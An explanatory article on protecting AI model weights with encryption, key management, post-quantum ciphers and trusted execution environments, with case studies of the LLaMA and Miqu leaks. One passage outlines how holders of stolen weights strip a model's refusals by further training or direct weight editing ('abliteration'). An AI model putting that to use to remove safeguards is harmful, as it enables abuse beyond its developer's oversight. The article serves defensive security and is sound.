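# Encrypting AI models so that only approved hardware or keyholders can run or read them

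## What is encrypted when a model is encrypted?

Encrypting an AI model means keeping its files in a form that only approved machines or keyholders can read. Developers want this because a large language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes text by predicting it a word-piece at a time) is very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. Its owner also often has to run it on someone else's machines, such as a cloud company's data centre, a customer's server or sometimes a phone. Ordinary file encryption has solved part of the problem for decades, at little expense. Nearly all the difficulty lies in running the model without exposing it.

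### What is in the files

Most of what a developer stores is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network gives useful answers. OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, describes them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". The developer also stores the architecture, which fixes the network's operations and their order, including the number of layers, their width and which numbers are multiplied together. The architecture fits in a short configuration file and some code. The serving code loads the weights into the memory of AI chips (GPUs or similar accelerators), turns the user's text into numbers, runs the network and turns the result back into text.

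Write W for the weights, f for the architecture and x for the user's input. The model's answer is

y = f(W, x)

and nothing else enters, apart from some deliberate randomness in the choice of words. Whoever holds W and f can therefore compute the same answers for any x, on any machine with enough memory, without the owner noticing. The copy has exactly the same bits as the original, so the thief's model is as good as the owner's.

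A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so a pocket-sized drive can hold many of them. Sending a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, still counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to monitor or block.

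A model's architecture is harder to keep secret than its weights. An engineer can memorize it, many researchers need to know it, and someone who steals the weights might infer it from their structure. For these reasons, RAND concentrates on the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic encrypt both the weights and the architecture, but deliberately leave the serving code readable. They recommend a generic loader that everyone involved can audit for leaks. The loader should contain none of the model owner's secrets, since anyone could reverse-engineer it to extract them.

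Encrypting a model does not protect the developer's know-how, which is not kept in a single file that could be encrypted. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that training methods and design tricks are found in source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

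### Why anyone would steal weights

The most obvious motive for stealing a model is to avoid the cost of training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running an existing model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word-pieces). On those 2024 figures, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. A government or rival laboratory might want the capability for its own use. Selling the output to the public is probably not the aim, since that would take a great many chips and mean competing with the developer's own service.

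Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a theft might give an attacker years of advantage. He was more worried about abuse, because if a model can help someone do something terrible, it matters little that its developer has a better one a few months later.

Someone who has a model's files can abuse it more easily because they can avoid or remove its safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, logging and account bans are applied through the developer's service, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids them. Other safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can change them. They can train the model a little further on examples of compliance, or edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a technique that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models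 are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions by its slang name, "abliteration". The computer scientist Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for anyone holding the weights. According to the same report, Anthropic was able to detect people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because the model runs on systems the company oversees.

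Stolen weights are worth less when comparable models are freely available. Many developers publish their weights, and RAND observes that guarding particular copies then has no value. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but outperforms some of them in certain categories. As open models approach closed ones, there is less reason to steal a closed model, unless it has a dangerous ability that the open ones lack. A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, without obtaining its weights (distillation). US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

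### Keys, wrapped keys and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The owner encrypts the model's weights W with a key k to produce a scrambled file C = E(k, W), and anyone with k can recover W = D(k, C). The standard example is AES, which has keys of up to 256 bits (32 bytes) and is fast enough to encrypt terabytes. The hard part is getting k to the recipient without anyone else seeing it.

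Public-key encryption provides a way to send the AES key securely. The recipient generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. These methods are much slower than AES, so engineers use them for short messages, such as a 32-byte AES key.

In envelope encryption, the owner encrypts the weights with a random data encryption key (the "data key"). They then encrypt the data key with a second key, called the key encryption key, and store the result (the "wrapped" key) next to the weights. To decrypt the model, a machine must first get whoever controls the key encryption key to unwrap the data key. To give another customer access, the owner only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again, without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights. The same is true when replacing the key encryption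 key, though that doesn't help if the data key has already leaked.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the outer key sits in a key management system, a service that performs operations with keys but never releases them. Reading the model then requires permission from the service rather than knowledge of the key. This makes casual leakage of keys much less likely, but attackers can target the permissions instead. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over the administrator's account at the model owner's cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to give himself access, and requests decryption, all without breaking the cipher.

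Signing uses similar mathematics to encryption but does not hide the file. The owner applies the private key to a short fingerprint of the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the file came from that owner and has not been changed since. A company that publishes its weights has no reason to encrypt them, but may well want to sign them so that users know they have the real ones.

Encryption alone does not prove who made a file. Anybody can use a recipient's public key to encrypt a doctored model, and the recipient will decrypt it without trouble and run the wrong model. Some modes of AES, such as AES-GCM, add a tag that exposes tampering by people without the key, but the tag shows only that somebody with the key made the file, and several parties may have it. A protected model generally needs separate guarantees of secrecy and authenticity, so that the weights stay hidden and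 the owner knows that the program requesting the key is the approved one.

### Where ordinary encryption stops

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are at rest when they are stored on a disk, in transit when they cross a network or travel on a drive, and in use when a processor computes with them. AES protects weights at rest, and the protocols that secure ordinary web traffic protect them in transit, but neither protects them in use.

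A model cannot run inference directly on weights encrypted with AES, because a good cipher destroys the numerical relations that multiplication depends on. During inference, the running of a trained model, each layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W. Suppose one weight is 3 and the input is 2, so the correct product is 6. AES in its common counter mode combines each byte of data with a secret random-looking byte, flipping the data bit wherever the secret bit is 1. If the secret byte is 181 (10110101 in binary), the weight 3 (00000011) becomes 182 (10110110). A processor that multiplies this encrypted weight by 2 gets 364, which becomes 108 when stored in a single byte. Decrypting 108 with the same secret byte gives 217 instead of 6.

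The machine therefore decrypts the weights before multiplying with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that inference needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, because methods of computing without decryption were not mature enough for models of this scale. A service that answers questions around the clock keeps the decrypted weights in its chips' memory the whole time, usually on many chips at once. Without further protection, an attacker who controls such a machine can read the weights from memory without having to decrypt the file on the disk.

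Engineers and cryptographers have proposed four answers.

- **Isolate the computation in hardware.** The weights are plain only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even its operator cannot read what runs there. A key service releases the decryption key only after the chip has sent a signed report of what it is running, which means that the owner has to trust the maker of the chip.
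- **Compute on encrypted numbers.** Homomorphic encryption uses special ciphers that survive addition and multiplication, while secure multi-party computation divides the work among several computers so that none sees the others' numbers. Either way no single machine ever holds the plain weights, at a heavy cost in speed.
- **Obfuscate the program.** Obfuscation rewrites the model as a program that still gives the same answers but whose workings nobody can read. Its holder can run it freely and, if the method works, learns nothing from the code that the answers would not have told them.
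- **Build a lock into the network.** The developer trains or alters the model so that it works well only for someone who supplies a secret, for example a hidden pattern in the input or a correction to scrambled weights. The files can then circulate openly, and the protection is as good as the lock's resistance to retraining.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI proposed keeping model weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and letting only authorised GPUs decrypt them.

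### Who is hiding what from whom

Three parties usually take part when a model runs. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two, and the user wants to hide their questions and answers. A hospital or law firm using the model cares more about the secrecy of those questions and answers than about the weights. The operator of the machines, typically a cloud company, has no secret of its own but wants to be able to show the others that it cannot see theirs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say each party should treat the others as possible attackers, and they note that a system can protect the user's data without protecting the model, or the reverse.

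Often two of the parties are the same. A developer with its own data centres is both owner and operator, and worries about its own staff and intruders. In the reverse case, a customer runs somebody else's model on its own hardware. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026; passage reproduced by Teun van der Weij on the forum LessWrong). The briefcases and guards protected the weights only in transit. Once the model is on Venado, the laboratory controls the machine that computes with OpenAI's weights, and its own secrets are, if anything, more sensitive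 than OpenAI's.

How well ordinary encryption protects a model depends very much on who is stealing it. Encryption at rest works well against an outsider who breaks into a storage server and copies the encrypted weights. The outsider gets a terabyte of unreadable data, provided that nobody left an unencrypted backup nearby.

Insiders are harder to stop, because some employees need the unencrypted weights or control the keys. The 32 experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a major source of risk, and the report lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among its 38 ways to get at weights. A company can reduce this risk partly without encryption. Most people who work with a model need to query it but never need to read its weights, so the company can give them an interface that doesn't permit copying. For models with capabilities dangerous enough to need the upper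 levels of RAND's security scale, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to hide the weights even from itself, from the start of training.

A licensed customer is allowed to run the model and, if it runs on the customer's own hardware, also physically possesses the machine. File encryption doesn't protect the model from this customer, who must have the key for the product to work.

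A state can play all of these roles by recruiting the insider, breaking into the supplier and attacking the network. It also has the resources to copy encrypted files today and keep them until someone steals the key or breaks the cipher. It is uncertain how capable states are. RAND's experts agreed much more about what ordinary criminals can do than about what states can do, and several with national security experience said that the public never hears of most state operations. Estimates of state capability based on known cases will therefore be too low.

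### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The source apparently had approved access. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version is 130 gigabytes, small enough to download over a home connection. Users of 4chan soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta sent takedown requests on copyright grounds, and at least one repository went offline, but the requests could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

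The Brookings researcher Chris Meserole told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because its model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

In the second case, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, around 28 January 2024. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Testers found the model surprisingly good, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some suspected that the French company Mistral had leaked it as a stunt. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained in a post that VentureBeat reproduces that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral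 had built on Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that its weights were rounded to fewer bits so that it would run on smaller machines. Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down.

RAND counts these episodes as one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. An operator can stop unauthorised use of a running model by closing the account, but it can't revoke a leaked file. The April 2026 Claude Mythos incident was unauthorised use of this kind. People without permission got access to the model, which Anthropic had restricted to 40 companies. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across those companies probably had access and that "it was bound to happen".

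Encryption at rest and in transit would not have stopped either leak. If Meta had encrypted LLaMA to each researcher's public key, each researcher would still have had the plain weights after decrypting it. Mistral's customer was in the same position. A password or a secret built into the network would have done little better if the recipient had known it, because a secret of a few bytes is easier to post online than 130 gigabytes of weights. Mistral's watermark could help only after a leak, by making the copy easier to trace and perhaps deterring the next employee.

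Hardware isolation fits the Mistral case well. If the customer's server had held the weights in plain form only inside a TEE, with the key sent straight to the chip, an employee who copied the disk would have obtained only ciphertext. Mistral may not have thought this worth the trouble, though, for a model that Mensch said it had "distributed quite openly". Hardware isolation fits the LLaMA case poorly because Meta gave out the weights for researchers to examine and retrain, and limiting them to querying the model would have defeated much of that purpose. Retraining can in principle take place inside a TEE too, but researchers cannot freely inspect weights that are kept secret from them.

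## What mathematical assumptions does the encryption rest on?

Someone who copies an encrypted model needs only the key to read it, and could find it by trying every possible key. The owner assumes that this search would take far too long and that there is no quicker way. Cryptographers call a problem computationally intractable when every known method of solving it would take an infeasible amount of time.

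Nobody has proved that AES has no attack quicker than those already known. Checking a guessed key is easy, since the attacker only has to decrypt a little of the file and see whether the result looks like weights. Mathematicians do not know whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are easy to check also has an easy method of finding them. If P does equal NP, there are easy methods of finding keys. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even then the damage would depend on how efficient those methods were, and that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a standardised cipher.

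Confidence in AES therefore rests on the failure of attacks since the late 1990s. The biclique attack of 2011, for many years the best one on the full cipher, is only about four times faster than trying every key. Attackers keep improving, and they now include AI systems. *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an attack on a simplified version of AES in July 2026. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. This hypothesis holds that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes time that grows exponentially with its size, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist reviewing the proof, asked OpenAI early on whether it affected encryption. The company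 had checked and was reasonably sure that it didn't break any.

### How long a key search takes

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose that an attacker tests 10^18 keys a second. The largest supercomputers do roughly that many arithmetic operations a second, and testing a key takes many operations, so the assumption is generous to him. Trying every key takes

3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^13 years

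which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average he finds the key halfway through. A machine a million times faster would still need eleven million years.

A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, about 1.2 × 10^77, and the same machine would take 3.7 × 10^51 years to try them all. Doubling the length of a key squares the number of possible values.

This arithmetic holds only for keys chosen at random. An ordinary keyboard has 95 characters, so if an engineer derives the key directly from an eight-character password, there are at most 95^8, or 6.6 × 10^15, possible keys. The same attacker can try all of them in less than a hundredth of a second, even though the file is still encrypted with AES-256.

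### AES-GCM and its limits

AES by itself scrambles a single block of 16 bytes. Encrypting a file also requires a mode of operation, usually Galois/Counter Mode (GCM). GCM uses AES to encrypt a running counter, which produces the stream of secret bytes that scrambles the file, and adds a 16-byte tag for detecting tampering.

Each stream starts from a nonce, a number that the owner must use only once with a given key. The nonce normally takes up 96 of the block's 128 bits, leaving 32 for the counter. GCM reserves two counter values for itself, so one nonce covers at most

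(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes ≈ 64 GiB, or 68.7 billion bytes.

A one-terabyte model is 10^12 ÷ (6.87 × 10^10) = 14.6 times the limit for one nonce, so the owner must split it into at least 15 chunks, each with its own nonce. A two-terabyte model needs at least 30. Engineers have good reason to use much smaller chunks anyway, because a machine should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, which it can only do once it has the whole chunk.

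The chunks also need numbers that an attacker can't change. A tag shows that a chunk is intact but not that it is in the right place, so somebody with access to the storage could swap two chunks or drop the last one undetected. GCM lets the owner attach unencrypted information that the tag also covers. This should include the model's version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks.

Using the same nonce twice is a serious mistake. Take the secret byte 181 from the earlier example, which turned the weight 3 into 182. If the same byte also encrypts a weight of 5, the result is 176. Combining the two encrypted bytes bit by bit gives 6, exactly what comes from combining 3 and 5 directly. In general, with ⊕ for this bitwise combination and S for the secret stream,

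C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

and the stream has vanished. An attacker who knows one of the two files can then read the other. That is quite plausible for AI models, because many private models start as public ones, as Mistral's leaked model did. If a company encrypts a public model and its own fine-tuned version with the same key and nonces, anyone can download the public weights and use them to unlock the private ones.

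A repeated nonce also lets the attacker forge tags. GCM computes each tag by evaluating a polynomial at a secret value H and adding a mask that depends on the nonce. Subtracting two tags with the same nonce removes the mask and leaves an equation for H with few enough solutions to test. The cryptographer Antoine Joux warned the US standards agency NIST about this, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) still refer to his warning. The GCM standard, *SP 800-38D*, devotes a section to keeping nonces unique.

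Repeated nonces are easy to avoid when encrypting model weights. The owner draws a new random data key for each version of the model and numbers the chunks from one. The risk is greater for a service that encrypts billions of small messages with one key. If it picks 96-bit nonces at random, the chance of a repeat after 2^32 messages is about one in eight billion, and it rises with the square of the number of messages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, avoids the problem in its key service by deriving a fresh key for each message. NIST has asked for comments on whether its revised standard should endorse a method of deriving such keys. Another remedy is AES-GCM-SIV, specified by the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which makes the stream depend on the message as well as the nonce. An accidental repeat then reveals little more than whether two messages were the same.

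### Public keys and quantum computers

The weights depend on public-key encryption only to deliver the data key. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the isolated program generates a temporary key pair, and the key service encrypts the data key with the public key. An eavesdropper who can decrypt that message gets the key to the whole model, however strong the AES encryption is.

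Older public-key methods rest on the difficulty of two problems, factoring and the discrete logarithm. RSA uses a number N that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. In the discrete logarithm problem, the attacker knows g, p and the remainder of g^x after division by p, and has to find x. Elliptic-curve methods replace these numbers with points on a curve, which makes the problem harder and allows shorter keys. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best attack on 2048-bit RSA with ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, that would take about 165 million years.

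A large quantum computer would factor a 2048-bit number in days or hours, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Shor turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 reveal the factors of 15, because 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5. For a 2048-bit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the exponents at once and make the answers that do not fit the period cancel out. The discrete logarithm problem contains a similar pattern, so the same method breaks elliptic-curve encryption.

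AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which reduces a search of n keys to about √n steps. Breaking AES-128 would then take about 2^64 steps, and AES-256 about 2^128. The steps must run in sequence, so extra machines help less than in an ordinary search. Even at one step per microsecond, which is optimistic because each step has to run AES on the quantum machine, 2^64 steps would take almost 600,000 years. An owner who wants a wider margin can use 256-bit keys with little added overhead.

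Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer have fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that it would take 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units that a quantum computer combines into reliable ones. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, made the same assumptions about the hardware and lowered the estimate to under one million, with a running time of under a week.

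Estimates from 2026 are lower still, but they assume different machines. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers computers made of individually trapped atoms, and gives about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048 in one design and 19,000 to 26,000 for a 256-bit elliptic curve. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026) gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA-2048, using superconducting qubits designed to suppress one kind of error. Under a less favourable assumption, the number of qubits doubles to about 45,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, a paper of 23 November used AI-assisted optimisation to make the attack on RSA-2048 more efficient again.

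A quantum computer with fewer qubits is not always easier to build. A Google study, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), discusses a design called Pinnacle that would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but it would take nearly a month and each qubit would have to connect to ten others. For elliptic curves, the Google researchers prefer a flat chip with half a million qubits because that approach is better understood, though no machine of either kind exists.

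Governments have set dates for replacing the public-key methods that a quantum computer could break, without waiting for a machine capable of doing it. NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). The most sensitive US federal systems must change how they exchange keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants high-priority systems moved by 2031 and everything by 2035. Google and the network company Cloudflare are aiming for 2029.

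### Lattices

ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, is the main replacement for existing methods of exchanging keys. Its security rests on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small deliberate errors.

Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Someone publishes two equations, 2x + 7y = 8 and 5x + 3y = 12, whose right-hand sides are each off by one from the correct values, 7 and 13. Solving the published equations gives x = 5 and y = 7 rather than the secret values. With only two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 possibilities. ML-KEM has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it, with or without a quantum computer. The legitimate recipient knows the secret and can remove the errors because they are small. The problem is equivalent to finding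 a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. Homomorphic encryption and many proposals for obfuscation also rest on lattices.

ML-KEM's equations have extra algebraic structure that saves space and time but may be a weakness. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of Claude, that exploits this structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm beats earlier attacks only when the structured pieces are extremely large, while the standardised schemes use pieces of size 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The group expects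 the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will apply to the sizes in use.

CIRG recommends moving to ML-KEM regardless, since a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break RSA. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For instance, a key service can use both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM to derive the key that protects its message, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

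Two days later, US agencies gave a vaguer warning that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency still told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The warning is hard to interpret from outside, but it suggests that a model owner should be able to replace a cipher without rebuilding the whole system.

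### Is stolen ciphertext worth keeping?

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait for a computer that can decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". To recover model weights this way, the attacker needs the terabyte of AES ciphertext and either a recording of the data key crossing the network under RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, or a stored copy of the key wrapped with one of them. The ciphertext alone is not enough because a quantum computer would not break AES. Switching to ML-KEM afterwards does not help, because the attacker already has the recording or the wrapped key.

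Stealing an encrypted model to decrypt later is worthwhile only if the model will still be worth having when a suitable quantum computer exists. Some experts see a significant chance of such a machine between 2029 and 2031, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026). For a theft in December 2026, that would mean a wait of about two to five years, and it could easily be longer.

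A model probably does not keep its commercial value that long. Few people would now go to much trouble to get the LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023, and open models already rival closed ones in some categories. An attacker who wants a current model would also do better to steal it unencrypted. Early quantum computers will be scarce and expensive, and Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg asks in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) why anyone would use one while there are "employees who will click a malicious link".

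A model's dangerous abilities can outlast its commercial value. A 2026 model that can give real help in making a biological weapon can still do so in 2033, long after its owner has stopped selling it. The old copy matters only if that ability hasn't become freely available by then, so the longer governments and developers keep it out of open models, the longer the encryption has to hold. Hacking abilities may become outdated faster, since software companies fix the flaws a model can exploit.

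Private data may need protection for longer than the model does. A model fine-tuned on a hospital's records can memorise parts of them, and users' questions travel over the same networks as the keys. The records and questions could still be sensitive in thirty years.

Harvesting therefore seems a fairly minor threat for most weights, but there is little reason to accept it, because the vulnerable message is tiny and the software to protect it is widely used. The Korea Times reports that 73 percent of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already has post-quantum encryption. Chips are harder to change, because attestations, the signed reports by which a chip shows what it is running, depend on a key fixed at manufacture. An attacker with a future quantum computer could forge these signatures to impersonate a chip that is still in service, though not to recover weights sent in the past. A data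 centre might have to replace the hardware to prevent such impersonation.

### The cipher, the chip and the scrambled network

Descriptions of protected models often combine three claims that have very different evidence behind them. One is the mathematical claim that AES is hard to break, which thousands of people have tried to refute for more than 25 years. A model owner can reasonably take it for granted, and if it turned out to be false, banks and armies would be affected as well as AI companies.

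The assumption that a chip keeps its key secret is about engineering, and no theorem about AES supports it. Key secrecy depends on the circuit design, the firmware, the factory and anyone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted such keys from real chips without breaking any cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list key secrecy among the things the service provider must guarantee, along with the chip's correct measurement of the software it runs.

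The third claim is that nobody can unscramble a network whose weights the developer has shuffled or altered. The number of possible arrangements is a poor measure of security, though advocates sometimes cite it to support this claim. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet newspaper readers solve such ciphers as puzzles, because common letters remain common and each correct guess makes the next one easier. Decrypting with an AES key that has one wrong bit yields only noise, so an attacker can't tell that the key is nearly right. But a half-restored network may already give better answers than a quarter-restored one, and the attacker can use that improvement as a guide. The attacker may also be able to compare the network with a public model, or retrain the damaged parts without finding the secret. Each scrambling scheme therefore needs its own tests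 against an attacker who has the files, some data and a reasonable amount of computing power.

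## How does a model's key reach only approved hardware?

The owner of an encrypted model has to send the data key to every machine that runs the model, including machines that a cloud company or a customer controls. The owner therefore wants evidence that the key is going to one particular program, in a part of the chip that the machine's administrators cannot read.

### Trusted execution environments

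On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. A cloud company also has a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and it can read the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks this access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: software outside it, even the operating system's kernel, cannot access its memory; debugging tools do not work inside it; and it can produce a signed attestation of the code it is running. The hardware has to enforce the isolation because an administrator could bypass a software barrier by loading more software.

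Most TEEs for AI, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, enclose a whole virtual machine. The processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary AES key (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data on the way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back, so unencrypted data exists only inside the processor. Intel's older SGX encloses a single process. This is harder to set up, but it leaves less code inside for an attacker to exploit because a whole virtual machine includes an operating system and its services.

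If debugging is enabled, an administrator could set a breakpoint just after the program decrypts the weights and copy them. Performance counters, which record how often certain events occur in a chip, can also reveal data indirectly.

An attestation depends on measurement, which means computing a short fingerprint (a hash) of each piece of software as it loads. In a common scheme the chip starts from a fixed value m₀ and, for the i-th piece of software sᵢ, computes

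mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The last value depends on every piece and on their order. Changing one byte of the loader gives a completely different result, and nobody knows how to find a different program that gives the same one. The chip signs the final value with a key that outsiders can trace to its manufacturer.

None of this guarantees that the model will run. The operator can refuse to start the program or switch off the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists such attacks among those its design does not prevent.

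### From the processor to the GPU

A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory. If only the CPU had a TEE, the program would have to send the unencrypted weights to a GPU the operator controls, over a PCIe connection the operator can tap. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with its own TEE, which works together with a TEE on the CPU.

NVIDIA burns a unique private identity key into the fuses of every H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that the chip is genuine. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University found evidence that only one small security processor on the chip can read the identity key. That processor signs attestations with a second key derived from the chip's built-in identity.

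To put an H100 into confidential mode, the operator's software requests the mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware, its built-in control software, then wipes the chip's state and memory, sets up a hardware firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. During start-up the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (secure boot). It also records measurements of what it loaded (measured boot), which let an outsider see which version of the genuine firmware is present. When the customer leaves, another reset wipes the GPU so the next customer cannot find the weights in its memory.

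The untrusted operator therefore controls whether the protection is on. He could leave it off or choose NVIDIA's developer mode for tuning programs, which turns the performance counters back on and disables security protections. The owner can guard against this by checking the attestation before sending any secret.

Next, the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the processor's TEE, agree on a shared secret using a standard protocol called SPDM. They derive separate session keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU cannot access the processor's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the weights with a session key and copies them to an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU reads them from there and decrypts them. An operator who reads the bounce buffer or taps the PCIe connection gets ciphertext. Newer hardware can instead encrypt the connection itself and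 let the GPU access the protected memory directly. NVIDIA describes both methods in its white paper on Hopper and Blackwell.

Once the weights arrive, the H100 keeps them unencrypted in its own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues note that the threat model excludes opening the package to probe it, because doing so is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts GPU memory. But when NVIDIA described Blackwell's protections in July 2026, it mentioned encrypting the links between GPUs and did not mention encrypting their memory, so a model owner who needs memory encryption may want to confirm it with NVIDIA.

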